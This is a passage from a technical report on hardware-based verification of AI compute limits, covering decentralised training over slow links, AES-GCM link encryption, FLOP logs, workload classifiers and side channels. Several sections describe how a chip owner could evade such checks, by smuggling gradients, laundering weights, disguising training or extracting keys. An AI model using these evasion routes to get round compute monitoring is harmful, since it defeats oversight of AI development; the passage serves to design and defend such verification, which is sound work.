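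At 1 megabit per second, the cap would work even against the method in the table that sends the least data, but it would also hinder legitimate work. Loading a new model the size of Llama 3 would take 75 days, because its parameters take up about as much space as a full set of gradients. A pod running a chatbot could send out roughly 31,000 tokens a second at four bytes each, or about 240 per accelerator, but a single one-megabyte image would take 8 seconds. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also says that a strict cap might permit text but not images or video. Owners would need exceptions for loading models, and each exception would give them another possible way to smuggle gradients.

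### Results from training over slow links

Several groups have now trained models this way outside the laboratory. Prime Intellect, an American company, finished training INTELLECT-1 in November 2024, using accelerators on three continents. The model had 10 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens. The participants pooled their changes about every 100 steps and sent one byte per parameter, as in the table's third column. In January 2025 Google DeepMind published a version of DiLoCo that sends different parts of the model in turn while training continues. This version reduced the bandwidth needed about 100-fold for models with billions of parameters, with similar quality.

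The largest of these runs so far appears to be Covenant-72B, which its developers reported in March 2026. The model has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens over the ordinary internet, with volunteers free to join and leave. Participants exchanged updates infrequently and compressed them heavily. Training took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. That is eight times as many as INTELLECT-1 but about an eightieth of what Meta used for Llama 3 in 2024. Nobody has publicly shown that the method works for a model at today's frontier.

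Google researchers reported in March 2025 that DiLoCo's results improved relative to ordinary training as models grew, in tests of up to 10 billion parameters. They also found that quality fell as the number of separate copies of the model rose, and they tested no more than eight. An owner evading a limit of 128 accelerators would need about a hundred copies for a run like Llama 3's, so the method's performance with many small groups matters more here than its performance with large models. A state with thousands of accelerators might accept a worse model or a longer run.

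Smaller pods would make evasion harder because DiLoCo normally needs a full copy of the model in each pod. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, including the optimiser's records. A pod of 128 H100s has about 10 terabytes of memory, enough in principle for a model of 600 billion parameters, while eight H100s could train one of only about 40 billion. To train a larger model, an owner would have to split each copy between pods, which requires much more communication. Pluralis Research, a decentralised-training company, reported in 2025 that it had split models with billions of parameters across connections as slow as 80 megabits per second, so this barrier may weaken. Newer accelerators also have more memory, so a limit that counts accelerators would permit larger models with each generation.

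Reinforcement learning is another difficulty, because much of it consists of running the model to produce attempts at a task, which looks like serving users. Prime Intellect used accelerators around the world to produce these attempts for INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model released in May 2025. Those accelerators needed regular copies of the updated model, about 64 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and sent back mostly text. Each copy would take about a minute to arrive at 1 gigabyte per second, but nearly six days at 1 megabit per second.

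O'Gara and colleagues expect decentralised training to weaken limits on cluster size more than it weakens chip licences or checks on a chip's location. A limit with a very low bandwidth cap could still work for a pod with a narrow purpose, such as serving text from one approved model. It is much less suitable as a general exemption for small clusters, because an owner could operate hundreds of them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that even sites with hundreds or a few thousand accelerators may need monitoring. Petrie and colleagues would set the maximum size low enough that a forbidden training run would be impractical even across many clusters. The regulator would have to assume how much slow links hold training back, and lower the limit whenever a better method of training over them appeared.

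## What encryption costs at the speed of AI interconnects

Once the trusted processors have exchanged session keys, every byte that leaves an accelerator must be encrypted. On an H100's NVLink, that can be 900 gigabytes per second. Petrie and Aarne chose AES-GCM for their design, and Nvidia and Graphcore have built it into their chips. AES-GCM suits fast links because hardware can do much of the computation before the data arrives.

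### How AES-GCM encrypts a stream

The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) scrambles a 16-byte block of data using a secret key. Galois/Counter Mode (GCM) is a way of applying AES to longer messages. *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (Dworkin, 2007), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out the GCM procedure.

The sender starts with a nonce, a number that it uses for only one message under a given key. The nonce is normally 96 bits long. The sender joins it to a 32-bit counter to make a 16-byte block and encrypts that block with AES, which produces 16 bytes of apparently random data. It then adds one to the counter and repeats the process until the combined output, called the keystream, is as long as the message.

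The sender combines the keystream with the message by XOR, a bit-by-bit operation that gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. If P<sub>i</sub> is the *i*th block of the message and K is the key, the encrypted block is

C<sub>i</sub> = P<sub>i</sub> XOR AES<sub>K</sub>(nonce, *i* + 1).

The recipient produces the same keystream from the same key and nonce, and a second XOR restores the message. Each block can be computed independently, so many circuits can work in parallel. If the next nonce is predictable, they can also prepare the keystream in advance, leaving only the XOR to do when the data arrives. Petrie and Aarne cite a commercial encryption circuit for PCIe that adds almost no delay.

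XOR alone does not protect against tampering, because anyone who flips a bit of the encrypted message flips the same bit of the decrypted one. GCM therefore adds an authentication tag, usually 16 bytes long. The sender encrypts a block of zeros to get a secret value H. It then works through the encrypted blocks, adding each to a running total by XOR and multiplying the total by H, in a form of arithmetic whose results always fit into 16 bytes:

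Y<sub>i</sub> = (Y<sub>i−1</sub> XOR C<sub>i</sub>) × H.

The sender includes the message's length in the same way. It then produces the tag by masking the total with the keystream block for counter value 1, which it reserves for this step. The recipient repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the tags differ. A tag can also cover data that must stay readable, such as the address a switch needs to forward a packet.

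Tags take up about 0.4% of bandwidth with 4-kilobyte packets and 6% with 256-byte packets. The receiver also has to hold each packet until it has checked the tag. At 100 gigabytes per second, a 4-kilobyte packet takes about 41 nanoseconds to arrive, so the wait is short.

### Why a nonce must never repeat

Two messages encrypted with the same key and nonce share a keystream. XORing the encrypted messages cancels the keystream, so anyone who knows one message can read the other. An attacker can usually work out H as well, and then make valid tags for altered messages. Dworkin considers keeping nonces unique almost as important as keeping the key secret.

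For a compute-use rule, forgery is a more serious danger than loss of secrecy, because the owner often already knows what its accelerators are sending. If a nonce repeated, the owner might be able to change the running count of computation in transit without the recipient noticing.

Choosing nonces at random is simple, but they can repeat by chance. Among *n* random 96-bit nonces, the probability of a repeat is about *n*²/2⁹⁷. NIST limits *n* to 2³² (about 4.3 billion) messages per key, which keeps the probability to roughly one in 8.6 billion. At 900 gigabytes per second, an accelerator sending 4-kilobyte packets uses about 220 million nonces per second and reaches the limit in about 20 seconds. (Nvidia's 900-gigabyte figure counts both directions, so a key used only for outgoing traffic would last about 40 seconds.) If an accelerator sent data at full speed under a single key for the 54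 days of Meta's Llama 3 training, it would probably repeat a nonce.

Changing keys frequently would avoid this, but some clusters could not do so fast enough. In the all-to-all cluster of 100,000 accelerators, wrapping each new session key for every partner would take 100 seconds, longer than the key would last.

It is easier for the sender to build nonces from a counter. Dworkin exempts 96-bit nonces built this way from the limit, and suggests using 32 bits to identify the device and 64 bits to number its messages. At the same speed, a 64-bit counter would last more than 2,600 years. Encrypted cluster formation suits this method because only one accelerator is supposed to encrypt under each session key. If an accelerator has several encryption circuits that share the key, each needs its own identifying number.

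A counter must not restart under an old key. If a power cut reset it to zero, the accelerator would reuse nonces. Dworkin requires the device either to resume from a value it has not yet used or to stop until it has a fresh key. The owner controls the power supply and could cut it repeatedly, so the safest policy is to use a new random session key after every restart.

Even with counting, a key must eventually be replaced, because the total amount of data it can safely encrypt is also limited. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says NIST's specification limits each key to 2⁶⁸ bytes, at which point an attacker would have a 50% chance of telling which of two messages the sender had encrypted. An H100's NVLink would take about ten years to carry that much data. AWS itself keeps the chance below 2⁻³², a limit that NVLink traffic would reach in about two hours. Replacing keys would take little computation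 if the devices derived each new key from a secret they already share, since this needs no public-key operations.

NIST is considering changes to the standard. Its *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2025) reports that participants at two workshops saw the limit on random nonces as a significant problem. One option is a version of GCM for a cipher with 32-byte blocks, which could allow 2⁶⁴ messages with random nonces. The other is an approved method of deriving fresh keys and nonces, which NIST expects to be quicker to deploy. A trusted processor that reliably counts its messages can use the count instead of random nonces, so it needs neither change.

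### The estimate for an H100

Petrie and Aarne estimate the cost of encryption by comparing it with the arithmetic an H100 can do. AES with a 256-bit key puts each block through 14 rounds of about four operations, which they round to 50 operations per byte. They add half as much again for the tag, making 75. An H100 can perform 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit integers, so the share of its computing power needed is

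bandwidth in bytes per second × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵).

| Traffic | Bandwidth | Operations per second | Share of an H100's computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe | 128 GB/s | 9.6 trillion | 0.5% |
| NVLink | 900 GB/s | 68 trillion | 3% |
| HBM | 3,000 GB/s | 225 trillion | 11% |

Petrie and Aarne's PCIe calculation contains a misprint. They give the bandwidth as 3,000 gigabytes per second, the same as for HBM, but their result of 0.5% is correct only for 128 gigabytes per second.

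Their report also includes a rough guess at the cost increase owners would tolerate: 1–2% in typical cases, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% with high-level support. If 3% of computing power meant 3% of cost, encrypting NVLink would be a significant burden for an owner who adopted it voluntarily but acceptable under regulation.

However, the H100's headline figure is a poor guide to how fast the chip can encrypt, because it covers multiplications and additions in circuits designed for matrices. AES mostly substitutes bytes from a table, rearranges them and combines them by XOR, and the tag needs an unusual kind of multiplication. Matrix circuits are badly suited to this work, so software encryption would have to run mainly on the chip's slower general-purpose cores and could take much more than 3% of their time.

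A dedicated circuit should use much less energy and space because its wiring is fixed for one cipher, so it doesn't have to fetch instructions or support other calculations. It can also leak less through side channels than software does. Petrie and Aarne give their figures only as order-of-magnitude estimates.

They also mention changing the accelerator's kernels so that it encrypts data itself. This might work on chips without encryption circuits, but they have not yet found a safe way to deliver the keys. The owner often writes the kernels and so might be able to read any key the kernels use.

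### What Graphcore built and measured

The clearest evidence on dedicated encryption circuits comes from Graphcore, a British company whose accelerators are called IPUs. *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2023) describes IPU Trusted Extensions, experimental security features that engineers from Microsoft and Graphcore added to a chip completed in 2020. The chip has four AES-GCM engines on the route to the host computer, two for each direction. Each engine can take in one 16-byte block per clock cycle and handles 16 gigabytes per second, so together they match the full speed of a PCIe 4.0 connection. All the security features together occupy less than 1% of the chip.

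An H100's NVLink would need about 56 such engines, 14 times as many. If the area grew in proportion, they would take up at most 14% of a similar chip. The actual share is probably much lower, because the 1% was itself an upper limit, it included circuits other than the engines, and newer manufacturing processes fit more into the same space. But Graphcore's result does not by itself show that encrypting a scale-up link takes little chip area.

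Vaswani and colleagues tested the extensions by training three small image-recognition networks on a standard set of 60,000 tiny pictures. Encryption and the related security steps made training 58% slower for the smallest network and 3% slower for the largest, which took 1,123 seconds instead of 1,089. Most of the extra time was spent starting and ending the secure session, and encryption during training accounted for 4% of it. If the 4% also applies to the largest network, encryption added between one and two seconds to that run.

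These tests put little load on the engines. With the security features on, the largest network processed 2,849 pictures per second. Even at four bytes per colour value, that is about 35 megabytes per second, roughly a thousandth of what the connection could carry in one direction. The results are good evidence that encrypting training data adds little overhead, but they do not show how the engines would perform on a busy interconnect. The prototype also used only one IPU, on a development board running at reduced speed, and did not encrypt the links between IPUs. Vaswani and colleagues say a later generation could add engines there.

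*GUARDAIN*, by Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, protected data and models on a Huawei Ascend 910A accelerator by changing its firmware. Performance when running language models fell by between 0.028%, for a model with 8 billion parameters, and 0.91%, for one with 125 million. *GUARDAIN* also encrypted traffic between the host and the accelerator, so its results have a similar limitation. An accelerator can spend a long time computing on a short question from a user, whereas accelerators that share a matrix multiplication have to exchange intermediate results throughout the work.

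### Nvidia's encrypted links

Nvidia sells GPUs that encrypt the data they exchange with a CPU. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how the company's confidential computing protects this connection. The GPU cannot access the CPU's protected memory, so the two exchange data through a shared area called a bounce buffer. Software on the CPU encrypts the data and puts it there, and the GPU copies it into its own memory and decrypts it. Results return the same way. Each side keeps its own count of messages and uses it to form the nonce, so a message that an attacker records and resends will fail the tag check.

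The extra copying and software encryption are slow. In 2023, Nvidia measured about 4 gigabytes per second on this route with Hopper GPUs, the generation that includes the H100, while the PCIe link itself could carry about 64 in each direction. The effect on users can still be small. Jianwei Zhu and colleagues benchmarked Hopper GPUs in 2024 and found that confidential computing slowed most language-model queries by less than 7% and had almost no effect with large models and long texts.

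Encrypting the PCIe link in hardware, which the PCIe standard calls Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), removes the bounce buffer. A companion protocol, TDISP, first establishes that the GPU can be trusted with direct access to the protected memory. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, Blackwell GPUs can use both if the CPU, firmware and drivers support them and any PCIe switch on the route can pass on the encrypted traffic. They expect hardware link encryption to be faster than the bounce buffer but do not say by how much.

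The links between GPUs matter more for a compute-use rule, and Nvidia has quickly extended encryption to them. On Hopper, a customer can use eight GPUs together in a protected mode, but the NVLink traffic between them is unencrypted. On Blackwell, Nvidia also encrypts NVLink, for up to eight GPUs. In January 2026, it announced that confidential computing on Rubin, the next generation, would cover all 72 GPUs in a rack and the NVLink connections between them.

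Blackwell is better evidence that encrypting a scale-up link is practical than the arithmetic on the H100, because Nvidia had to fit the encryption circuits into a commercial chip. Nertney and Mandakolathur do not report how much encryption slows NVLink or how much of the chip the circuits occupy. A verifier would want independent tests with the traffic of a large training run, where any delay could leave thousands of accelerators idle.

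Nvidia's system also gives the keys to the wrong party for enforcing a compute-use rule. The GPU's firmware and the driver in the customer's virtual machine agree on the keys. If the owner is also the customer, it controls the software at one end and can read whatever arrives there. Encryption also does not stop the owner from adding more accelerators. A flexHEG system could use similar encryption circuits, but the trusted processor would have to load the keys and keep them from the owner's software.

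Confidential computing can remove evidence that a verifier could use. In this mode, Nvidia turns off the GPU's performance counters because they might reveal what a customer is doing, and gives the server's management controller only basic information about the card's health. A trusted processor that relied on either source would need an exception to these restrictions. Researchers have also published physical attacks on confidential computing.

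### Checking a random sample

If the hardware is too slow to encrypt everything, Petrie and Aarne suggest leaving the traffic unencrypted and authenticating only a random sample of it. The sender's and recipient's trusted processors secretly share a key and a random seed. The seed determines which blocks of data carry a genuine authentication tag, for example one in a hundred on average, and the rest carry a meaningless number that looks the same. The recipient checks a random selection of the genuine tags.

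If the recipient checks one genuine tag in ten, it effectively checks one block in a thousand, the same rate as in the earlier example of device inspections. The odds are therefore the same, with a 63% chance of catching at least one of 1,000 altered blocks (about 4 megabytes at 4 kilobytes per block), but only a 0.1% chance of detection if only one block is altered.

This works better the more data a cheat has to change. In the heavily compressed training method from the previous section, an owner might smuggle in 8 gigabytes of gradients at a time. That is about two million blocks, of which the recipient would check around 2,000, so the owner would almost certainly be caught. But changing a running total of computation might take only one block, so Petrie and Aarne would always authenticate high-priority blocks, such as those that carry compute counts. Kernels should get the same treatment,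 since a small change to one can alter an entire calculation.

The owner must not be able to learn which blocks matter. Petrie and Aarne would keep the encryption hardware running constantly, because bursts of activity could reveal when it was making a genuine tag. The recipient chooses its own sample so that an attacker cannot use a spare device to test whether a given change will pass. For the same reason, the system should respond to a false tag somewhat unpredictably, perhaps by slowing the accelerator after a delay.

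The biggest loss is secrecy, because anyone with access to the network could read the traffic, including model weights. In the earlier example of a cluster of accelerators A, B and C, the unapproved accelerator D could now read everything A sent. The trusted processors could no longer limit the cluster by withholding keys. D would still risk detection if it sent results back, but it could copy the model and continue training it elsewhere. An owner could add its own encryption against outsiders, but this would not stop an owner who wanted D to take part.

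Sampling also sacrifices certainty, which Petrie and Aarne warn makes the system's security much harder to analyse. A middle option is to authenticate every block without encrypting any. They estimate that the authentication tag accounts for a third of the 75 operations per byte, so authenticating all NVLink traffic would take about 1% of an H100's computing power. Sampling is therefore most useful on existing equipment without fast encryption circuits, and only for rules that still work when the owner can read the traffic.

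## Turning observed traffic into a count of training compute

A trusted processor that can authenticate traffic can also attach a count of computation to it. Governments already use such counts as a rough measure of a model's capability. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ training operations, and from October 2023 until January 2025 a US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶. A limit on total training operations is the first item in Petrie and colleagues' 2024 list of possible rules.

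One accelerator's activity reveals little about a training run's total compute. At 400 trillion operations per second, an H100 performs about 1.9 × 10²¹ operations in 54 days, less than a five-thousandth of the EU's threshold. Its matrix multiplications also don't reveal whether it is working alone.

The simplest way to find the total is to have the owner declare how many accelerators it has and what they are doing, but the owner could lie. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a developer that claims to use 80% of its data centre to serve users when all of it is working on one training run. A cloud provider might notice this from the network connections, but it could still miss a single run whose stages were presented as unrelated runs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that a state running its own data centres could split a large job into innocent-looking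 small ones.

Petrie and Aarne's solution is to send a record, called the FLOP log, with each encrypted message. The log lists every accelerator whose work could have contributed to the data and how many operations each has performed. It is named after floating-point operations, the usual unit of AI computation.

### How the log works

1. The owner switches each accelerator off for long enough to clear its memory, then restarts it.
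2. The interlock gives the accelerator a new session ID and sets the counter for that ID to zero.
3. As the accelerator works, the interlock raises the counter.
4. The interlock sends its whole log ahead of any outgoing data.
5. The receiving interlock adds any sources that are missing from its own log. Where both logs list the same source, it keeps the higher count.
6. The sum of all the entries is the total for the data.

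The receiver keeps a count L(s) for each source *s*. When a log arrives with a count M(s) for that source, the receiver sets L(s) to max(L(s), M(s)). The total is the sum of L(s) over all sources.

The table follows three accelerators, A, B and C. The last column shows what would happen if each kept only one running total and added every total it received.

| Event | Receiver's log | Sum of the log | Single running total |
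|---|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B | A 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| B performs 1,000 and sends the result to A and C | At A: A 2,000, B 1,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| A performs 400 more, C performs 500, and A sends its result to C | At C: A 2,400, B 1,000, C 500 | 3,900 | 8,900 |

In the second row, B returns a total of 3,000 that already includes A's 2,000 operations. A adds this to its own 2,000 and gets 5,000. If two accelerators kept swapping totals this way, both totals would double each time, and after 30 swaps the count would be about a billion times too high. Keeping the higher of the two totals would avoid double counting but miss work that accelerators had done in parallel.

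Distributed databases use the same method, called a grow-only counter. Receiving the same message again, even by another route, does not change the count, and the other accelerators can keep counting if one fails.

The log gives an upper limit, because it includes everything an accelerator has done since its last restart, whether or not that work affected the data. An owner that runs unrelated jobs one after another would need to restart the accelerators between them. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge one exception, which is that the log misses work on results that an accelerator never sends. If a thousand accelerators each tried to solve a problem and only the successful one sent its answer, the log would show about a thousandth of the work.

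When data leaves the system, the trusted processor signs a certificate containing the log. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests comparing the total computation on all of an owner's certificates with the capacity of the owner's known chips. This could reveal that the owner withheld some certificates, because some of the chips' computing time would be unexplained.

The method depends on an accurate count at each accelerator. Petrie and Aarne assume the interlock can get this count from the chip's performance counters, the kernels it runs or its power use. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) warn that a host computer with enough privileges can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counters. They tested an alternative that sends the GPU timed calculations and looks for delays caused by other work. This can show that a chip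 is busy, but not how many operations it has performed for a particular model.

The rule must also define which operations count. The standard formula for training compute is about six operations per parameter per token, but developers often discard intermediate results to save memory and recompute them later. Repeating the whole forward pass adds two more operations per parameter per token, so the hardware's count would be a third higher than the formula's result.

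### The cost of sending the log

Each accelerator's log entry uses 16 bytes for the session ID and 12 for the count. For a million accelerators, Petrie and Aarne estimate a log of about 30 megabytes, which a network card handling 100 gigabytes per second could send in 0.3 milliseconds. Receiving such logs from 64 partners would take about 19 milliseconds, or 0.3% of a six-second training step.

Small messages are more of a problem. In a model as wide as the largest Llama 3, the intermediate results for one token are about 32 kilobytes, roughly a thousandth the size of the log. Petrie and Aarne suggest that some nodes could summarise the counts for whole groups of accelerators. The groups would have to be separate, since overlapping summaries would bring back the double counting. Interlocks could also send only the entries that had changed since their last message to the same partner.

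Streaming also complicates the count, because an accelerator may start sending a result before it has finished computing it. Operations performed after the log has been sent could then affect the rest of the message. Petrie and Aarne would add a reserve to the sender's count. An accelerator that has performed 2,000 operations and expects to perform up to 100 more while sending would log 2,100. If it exceeded that number, the interlock would stop the transmission. The interlock would also hold back incoming data until the transmission ended, so that uncounted work from elsewhere could not affect the output.

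Receivers keep the highest count from each source rather than adding successive counts, so the reserve does not build up across messages. Sending one gigabyte at 100 gigabytes per second takes 10 milliseconds, during which an H100 performs about 4 trillion operations. Reserves of that size for a million accelerators would add 4 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than a millionth of the EU's threshold.

Holding back incoming data could add more overhead. Accelerators often send and receive at the same time when they pool gradients, so another gigabyte could arrive during those 10 milliseconds. The interlock would need a buffer big enough for it, or the accelerators would have to exchange data in smaller pieces.

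### Laundering through outside data

An owner could try to avoid the limit by taking results out of the system and bringing them back without their log. For example, it could load the weights from one training run into a restarted cluster as "external data", and the count would begin again from zero. Clusters running at the same time could also pass results to each other this way. Petrie and Aarne call this laundering. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that an owner could disguise the weights by encoding them in harmless-looking inputs.

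The interlock cannot block all outside data, because a model needs text to train on and questions to answer. It could instead hash everything that enters and log the hash and the amount of data. An auditor who has inspected the same data can then publish a matching hash and confirm that people produced the data, perhaps after tracing the sources of a random sample. A sample could easily miss a small amount of hidden data, and auditors have no reliable way to tell a model's writing from a person's.

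The other remedy is to impose a delay. An auditor would only have to confirm that the hash existed a certain time ago, which a dated entry in a public blockchain could prove. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would hash and timestamp all traffic entering or leaving a data centre, and those timestamps could also provide the dates.

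Petrie and Aarne think a delay of a few seconds might be enough to hinder clusters that were secretly working in parallel. Such a delay would work against ordinary training, which exchanges gradients every few seconds, but would do little against the slow-link methods described earlier, in which clusters may exchange data only once every 50 minutes.

For runs done in sequence, the delay would have to last months. Petrie and Aarne imagine a system that stops each run at 10²⁶ operations and makes its results wait three months before they can re-enter. They say reaching 10²⁷ would take at least 30 months. Ten runs have nine gaps between them, so the waiting would take 27 months, plus the time for the runs themselves. With 100,000 H100s at 400 trillion operations per second each, each run would last about 29 days and the whole process roughly three years. The owner could use the accelerators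 for other models during each wait, so the delay slows one model's progress without reducing the total amount of training.

A chatbot cannot wait for an auditor to approve each question, so Petrie and Aarne would let small amounts of unexplained data enter immediately and keep a running total in the log. The right size for this allowance is hard to determine. At one gigabyte a day, the weights of the largest Llama 3 would take more than two years to enter, but a billion tokens of text would take only about four days. That text could be a stronger model's answers to difficult problems. Training a smaller model on such answers (distillation) can pass on some of the stronger model's abilities without its weights. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out that distillation weakens the connection between a deployed model's capability and the original training run.

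### Declared calculations and memory snapshots

Enforcing a rule about training methods or required safety tests takes a fuller record than a count of operations, because the count doesn't show what the operations were for. Petrie and Aarne propose that developers declare a compute graph, which lists each mathematical operation, the blocks of data it used and where the results went. The trusted processor could check the declaration by recomputing randomly chosen parts of the work.

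A developer could declare the whole graph in advance if the calculation always follows the same path. This would not work for a model such as DeepSeek's V3, which selects the parameters to use for each token as it runs. Also, no general method can determine from code alone how every possible program will behave. Petrie and Aarne therefore favour a dynamic declaration, in which the software reports each operation as it happens.

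The resulting log could be very large. Petrie and Aarne assume that an accelerator runs 10 kernels per second and that each takes a kilobyte to describe. The log would then grow by 10 kilobytes per second for one accelerator and 1 gigabyte per second for 100,000. Over 54 days, each accelerator would produce 47 gigabytes, which it could store locally, but a full copy of the cluster's log would take up 4.7 petabytes. The assumed rate may be much too low, since many kernels finish in under a millisecond. The trusted processors would have to divide the analysis among themselves and keep only short summaries, as they do with the FLOP log.

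No working system of this kind exists for accelerator clusters. Petrie and Aarne estimate that creating the description language and checking system would take about 20 person-years, and tools to translate existing kernels another four. They allow four person-years for basic checks, such as counting operations, and at least 10 to explore harder ones, such as detecting reinforcement learning or verifying that a developer has run safety tests properly.

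Memory snapshots would require less new technology. An auditor would check them against the owner's training records, as in Shavit's 2023 scheme. The trusted processor would store only hashes of the memory, taken at random times, and the owner would have to produce the matching contents. The hashes are tiny, but a full copy of the memory of 16,000 H100s is about 1.3 petabytes.

A snapshot audit would also take skilled engineers a long time and could expose trade secrets. Petrie and Aarne suggest keeping the records on site and opening them only after an incident, as with an aircraft's flight recorder. Regulators could also wait to open them until the information was no longer commercially sensitive.

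### Telling training from other work

A classifier, a program that learns to recognise types of work from measurements, could look for training without needing a detailed declaration. Researchers published several tests of this idea in 2026. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia GPUs already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models. Over five rounds, they disguised training in new ways and then retrained the classifier to catch it.

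In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the current in the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 with an external probe. Their recordings covered 17 language models and 25 workloads unrelated to AI. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated the power use of a whole data centre. They looked for the rhythm of large training runs, in which accelerators alternate between computing and communicating about once a second.

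Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded a real H200 running permitted work, ordinary training and five kinds of disguised training. He built the detector from the recordings of permitted work alone, and it flagged anything that differed from them.

| Evidence | Undisguised work | Most effective disguise tested |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in readings from nine GPU models | 98.2% classified correctly | 43–87% detected |
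| Current in one H200 | 97% classified correctly | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Simulated power use of a data centre | At least 96% of training detected | As little as 27% detected in five minutes, but at least 87% over a day |
| Current in one H200, compared with permitted work | All training detected | At least 99.9% detected |

Hiding training usually slowed it down or required more computation. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested reduced training speed by 28–69%. In small training experiments by Kimpson and colleagues, the best disguise required 93–267% more computation to reach the same result. Larger jobs were also harder to hide. Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6% of disguised training that was spread over several GPUs, though they used no more than eight at a time.

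False alarms could overwhelm inspectors in a large data centre. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work as training, which would mean about 3,000 false flags for each round of readings from 100,000 accelerators. Kimpson's detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, a rate that would produce about 11,000 an hour across 100,000 GPUs. The GPU was in use for only half an hour of that time, so the test is weak evidence of how often false alarms would occur while a chip is serving users. A verifier would need to combine readings from many chips over a long period before sending anyone to investigate.

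The results also depend on trustworthy measurements. Rahman and Tajdari assume that hardware protections stop the owner from changing the readings. Gargiulo and Kulp note that without such protections, an owner could replay readings from a permitted job while running a forbidden one. An external probe avoids this problem but requires physical access and protection against tampering.

Kimpson's method depends on recordings that contain only permitted work. When training made up about 5% of the recordings used to set the alarm threshold, the detector missed all of the hidden training that most resembled permitted work, and it gave no sign that anything was wrong. His tests used one small model with 168 million parameters, whereas a commercial data centre may run many models under changing demand.

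A classifier may be a better deterrent if the verifier keeps old measurements. Petrie and Aarne suggest rechecking them whenever the classifier improves. A covert adversary would then have to worry about future classifiers as well as the current one.

### Does the count still reflect capability?

Even an accurate count is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Training Llama 3's largest version took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, well above the EU's threshold. DeepSeek's V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴, well below it, yet V3 matched or beat the Llama model on most of the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported.

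Reinforcement learning can widen the gap between a model's operation count and its ability. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) puts the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a reasoning model built on V3, at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the computation used for its initial training. DeepSeek reported that the model's score on a difficult mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71% during that stage. The 2025 paper also found that reinforcement-learning methods plateau at different levels of performance, so two models with the same operation count may differ considerably in ability.

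The distinction between training and inference (running a finished model) may also stop being a reliable basis for rules as models gain more from fine-tuning and from extra computation while they answer, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Classifiers would be less reliable too if the two kinds of work came to look alike. The FLOP log avoids part of this problem because it counts the attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning, as long as the results reach the accelerators that update the weights.

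A cap on training computation is harder to apply to computation used after training. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) discusses a hypothesis by Villalobos and Atkinson that halving training computation and doubling inference computation leaves performance unchanged. If so, a model trained with 10²⁵ operations could match one trained with 10²⁶ by using ten times as much computation per answer. The hypothesis is unlikely to hold indefinitely, but even a limited trade-off would let an owner stay under the cap and recover some of the lost performance by using more computation at inference.

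*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* suggests measuring training and inference compute together as a weighted sum of their logarithms, though it describes this measure as imperfect. Equal weights would correspond to Villalobos and Atkinson's hypothesis, but regulators would need evidence from many models and tasks to choose the weights.

According to *Beyond Training* (2026), it is already practical to estimate inference computation by counting the tokens a model generates while reasoning. The company running the model would normally supply those counts. A FLOP log could provide a separate check, since the weights would arrive with their training count and the accelerators serving users would add their own operations. However, the log in Petrie and Aarne's design combines all the operations an accelerator has performed since its last restart, so the interlock would need a separate counter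 for each request to measure the computation behind one answer.

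## Side channels and how to resist them

Anyone who learned the secret keys that protect a FLOP log could lower the count and attach a valid authentication tag. AES-GCM makes it impractical to work out a key from the encrypted messages, but a chip can still reveal it through unintended leaks called side channels. The time a calculation takes, the power it draws and the radiation it emits may all depend slightly on the data.

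The owner of an accelerator is unusually well placed to exploit side channels. It has the device on its premises for years, controls its power and cooling, and decides what it runs. It can repeat an operation millions of times and stop all other work to reduce interference. The attack may also leave no trace, because a tamper-evident enclosure shows whether someone has opened it but can't reveal that someone has measured the current in the cable outside. Petrie and Aarne require protection against attacks that leave the device intact, because an owner could repeat them across many devices.

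Nvidia's confidential computing has a narrower aim. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, it is designed to protect against software attacks, attacks on the cryptography, attempts to restore old software or resend old data, and basic physical attacks such as reading data from a PCIe or memory connection. It excludes sophisticated physical attacks and denial of service, such as cutting a GPU's power. Their section on side-channel attacks covers the server's management controller, which gives technicians remote access to the whole machine. It does not cover power use or radiation. This protection may be enough for a cloud customer, but a verifier has to allow for an owner who attacks the hardware with laboratory equipment.

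### What a stolen key would allow

An owner who learned a session key during a job could deceive the verifier by changing the compute counts in the traffic or letting an unapproved accelerator join. An outsider who stole the same key would mainly harm the owner, whose model weights might be in the traffic. After the job, the key would be useful only for reading recorded traffic.

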